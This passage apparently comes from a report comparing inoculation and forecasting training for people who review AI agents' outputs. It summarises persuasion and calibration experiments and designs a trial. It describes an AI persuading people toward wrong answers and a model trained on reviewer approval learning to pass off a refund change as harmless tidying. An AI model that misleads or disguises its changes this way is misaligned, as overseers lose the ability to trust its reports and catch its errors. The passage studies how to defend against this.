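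Quiz takers worked either alone, with a human persuader, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Nobody yet knew the answers to the forecasting questions, so persuaders saw the trend over the previous two weeks instead.

| | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer | Average confidence |
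|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% (no persuader) | 70.2% (no persuader) | 66.5% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 78.9% |

The persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so people who talked to Claude got about 69% right overall. They were no more accurate than people working alone, but their confidence was 12 points higher. This is the kind of error that calibration training should reduce. (The confidence scale ran from 0 to 100, although a pure guess between two answers should be 50, so these figures are not quite probabilities.)

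When Liu and colleagues left out the forecasting questions, Claude's effects on accuracy grew to a gain of about 14 points and a loss of about 19. Recent trends failed to continue on 4 of the 18 forecasting questions, which made the "wrong" answer right on those four, so the larger effects without forecasting questions do not mean that forecasts are harder to influence.

One result gives more hope that overseers can learn without feedback. Some people stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Nobody learned the correct answers until the end, yet people ended up with Claude's answer 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% of the time afterwards. This drop cannot be due only to stubborn people being more likely to have the experience, because human persuaders' success rate barely fell in the same situation.

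By contrast, without feedback, Jones's participants did not learn to distrust a bad assistant. The results may differ because many of Liu's questions were easy enough for people to be certain of the answer. An overseer who knows the refund code could lower an agent's rating after one obvious mistake, but an overseer who only half suspects a mistake may not.

Whether people choose to consult the AI may matter too. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy among people who had asked an AI for advice. In a second study, simply being shown advice had no such effect. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so the first result does not prove that asking caused the difference.

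### Teaching calibration to people who use AI

A recent experiment taught calibration by showing people an AI's probabilities. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show a type of cell associated with cancer. They learned the right answer after each of the first 100 judgements, saw an AI's assessment after each of the next 100, and then judged new cells without help.

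Each participant saw one of three versions of the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. The original version gave probabilities that understated how often it was right. The corrected version gave probabilities that matched its accuracy, so they were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the images. The third version gave only a label.

Only the cautious version improved people's calibration. That group's average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so their probabilities were typically off by about 20 percentage points instead of 25. All three groups were far too confident at the start, when they classified about 70% of cells correctly but gave almost half of their probabilities in the extreme ranges.

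Accuracy rose by three or four points whichever version people saw. The cautious version made people less certain in general but did not teach them which cells were difficult. For an overseer, this would be like lowering confidence from 99% towards 90% for every output. The overseer would have a reason to test more, but no guidance on what to test first.

The experiment used a single visual task and tested people in the same session, so the improvement might not last or carry over to other work. It also relied on figures that made the AI look less reliable than it was. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* warns against using such figures covertly, and in review work they would distort the record that overseers are supposed to start from.

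The paper cites earlier research in which neither right-or-wrong feedback nor scoring rules improved calibration. This seems to conflict with *Learning to Trust*, in which people given feedback improved from 62% to 86% accuracy over 50 rounds when the AI's confidence was a sensible guide. But the AI's confidence was the only number they had to interpret, and a perfect judge could have used it to reach 97%.

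### Comparing the two kinds of training

The two kinds of training have mostly been studied with different people and materials, so the table compares separate bodies of evidence:

| | Inoculation | Forecasting training | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | Disputed, and no gain from games in independent tests | Better resolution in both years reported | Data, but on news and world events |
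| Durability | A text lost about half its effect in eight days | Gains over seasons of eight to ten months | Data, but only the forecasters had scores and material to reread |
| Transfer | Weak and mixed for untaught tactics | Gains across many kinds of political question | Data within each field, inference for AI review |
| Cost | Often seconds or minutes, plus boosters | Under an hour, plus a probability for every output and a record of outcomes | Data on course length, inference on the rest |
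| Need for ground truth | Little for teaching, but some to test whether it works | Essential for the error rate and the scores | Follows from the methods |
| Persuader that adapts | Taught tactics may give way to others | The method still applies, but old error rates mislead | Inference |

Forecasting training has its clearest advantage over inoculation in improving discernment, the ability to tell cases apart. The Good Judgment Project found in a large randomised experiment that training improved resolution, while researchers still disagree about whether inoculation does more than make people suspicious. But the blood-cell experiment shows that people can become better calibrated without becoming more discerning. Overseers also need information that helps them distinguish cases, such as the agent's record on refund changes or the traffic light that helped physicians in Pakistan.

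It is harder to say which training has longer-lasting effects, because tournament forecasters practised for months, while people who read a page about climate change had no reason to think about it again. Forecasting has a practical advantage for retention, because writing down a probability for each output reminds the overseer of the method.

Both kinds of training have problems with transfer. An overseer can apply the habit of starting from a base rate to code, contracts or medical answers, but the base rate does not transfer. A new agent has no record, and even 100 thorough checks give only a rough estimate of its error rate. If ten of the 100 outputs are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Inoculation may be more useful in an agent's first weeks, when an overseer can recognise flattery but has no reliable base rate.

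The strongest reason not to rely on forecasting alone is that it needs ground truth. When errors take a long time to surface, as they do in contract summaries, nobody can score the overseer's probability or work out the agent's error rate unless the company pays for careful checks on a sample. Inoculation requires only examples of known tricks, but without ground truth an employer could not tell whether those examples had made overseers better or merely more suspicious.

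A persuader that adapts should do less damage to forecasting than to inoculation. Suppose developers train the next model on overseers' verdicts until its wrong outputs are as convincing as its right ones. Being convinced is then no evidence that an output is right, so the overseer's estimate should stay at 90% instead of rising to 91%. An overseer who already gave the argument little weight would be off by only one percentage point.

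But the new model's error rate may be different. If it is wrong 20% of the time and overseers still start by assuming it is right 90% of the time, they will trust it too much until they have seen enough of its errors to adjust. In the version of the *Learning to Trust* experiment where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people still had not learned this by the last 20 rounds, even with feedback after every round. Overseers may be equally slow to notice when an agent's confident tone stops being a sign that it is right.

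A model could also learn to make its changes look as if they belong to a safer group. For example, if reviewers pass formatting changes quickly, an agent trained on their approval might describe a change to refunds as tidying up. The employer should sort changes by facts the agent cannot easily disguise, such as which files it altered, and not by the agent's description.

### A head-to-head trial

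To find out which training works better, researchers would have to test both on similar reviewers, using the same AI outputs. They could randomly assign developers to a 45-minute inoculation course, a 45-minute forecasting course, both or neither. Everyone would spend 90 minutes in training, with an irrelevant lesson filling any spare time, so that extra attention could not explain the results.

All four groups should see the agent's record, including its error rate on refund changes. Otherwise the forecasting group might do better only because it had more information. They should also practise on the same 20 changes and learn whether their verdicts were correct, since feedback can help even people who take neither course. The forecasting group would also see its Brier scores, because scoring is part of that training.

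The test might consist of 100 changes over several working days, ten of them with real faults discovered later. Faults must be about as common in the test as in the record. If the fault rate were 10% in the record but 30% in the test, reviewers who used the record correctly would lose marks for it.

The researchers would write a plain and a persuasive description of every code change, sound or faulty, and show each reviewer one of the two at random. Half of the persuasive descriptions should use tactics that the inoculation course left out, such as claimed authority if the course taught flattery. Reviewers could run the code and ask the agent questions, as they would at work.

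For each change, reviewers would give a verdict and a probability that it is correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that measured accuracy, reliance on the AI and calibration as explanations became more persuasive. A trial of overseers should measure these too, along with d′, response bias, resolution and time spent. Writing down a probability may itself make people more careful, so a small extra group should give only verdicts.

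These measures would show whether inoculated reviewers have only become more suspicious, rejecting more sound changes as well as more faulty ones. They would also show whether forecasting has improved calibration but not resolution, which would mean that reviewers know better how much to trust the agent overall but not which changes to doubt. Taking both courses might help most, because inoculation could reduce the influence of the agent's wording while forecasting gives reviewers a sensible starting estimate. But the combination could backfire if reviewers who have already allowed for the agent's error rate lower their trust again when it flatters them.

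To measure durability, the researchers could test some reviewers straight away, others after a month and the rest after three months. To study adaptation, they could train a separate copy of the agent on each group's verdicts, then give each group a new batch from its own copy. This last round would be useful to employers because a course that works only against an older model would need constant replacement.

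The trial would need about 350 reviewers to show whether each course works on average, given the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations. It would need about 700 to show that one course is better than the other by the same amount, and about 1,400 to show that the combination does better or worse than the sum of its parts. These figures are for a single test, so splitting reviewers between three test dates would require more. A sensible first trial would recruit 700 reviewers from several companies and leave out the later tests and the retrained agents.
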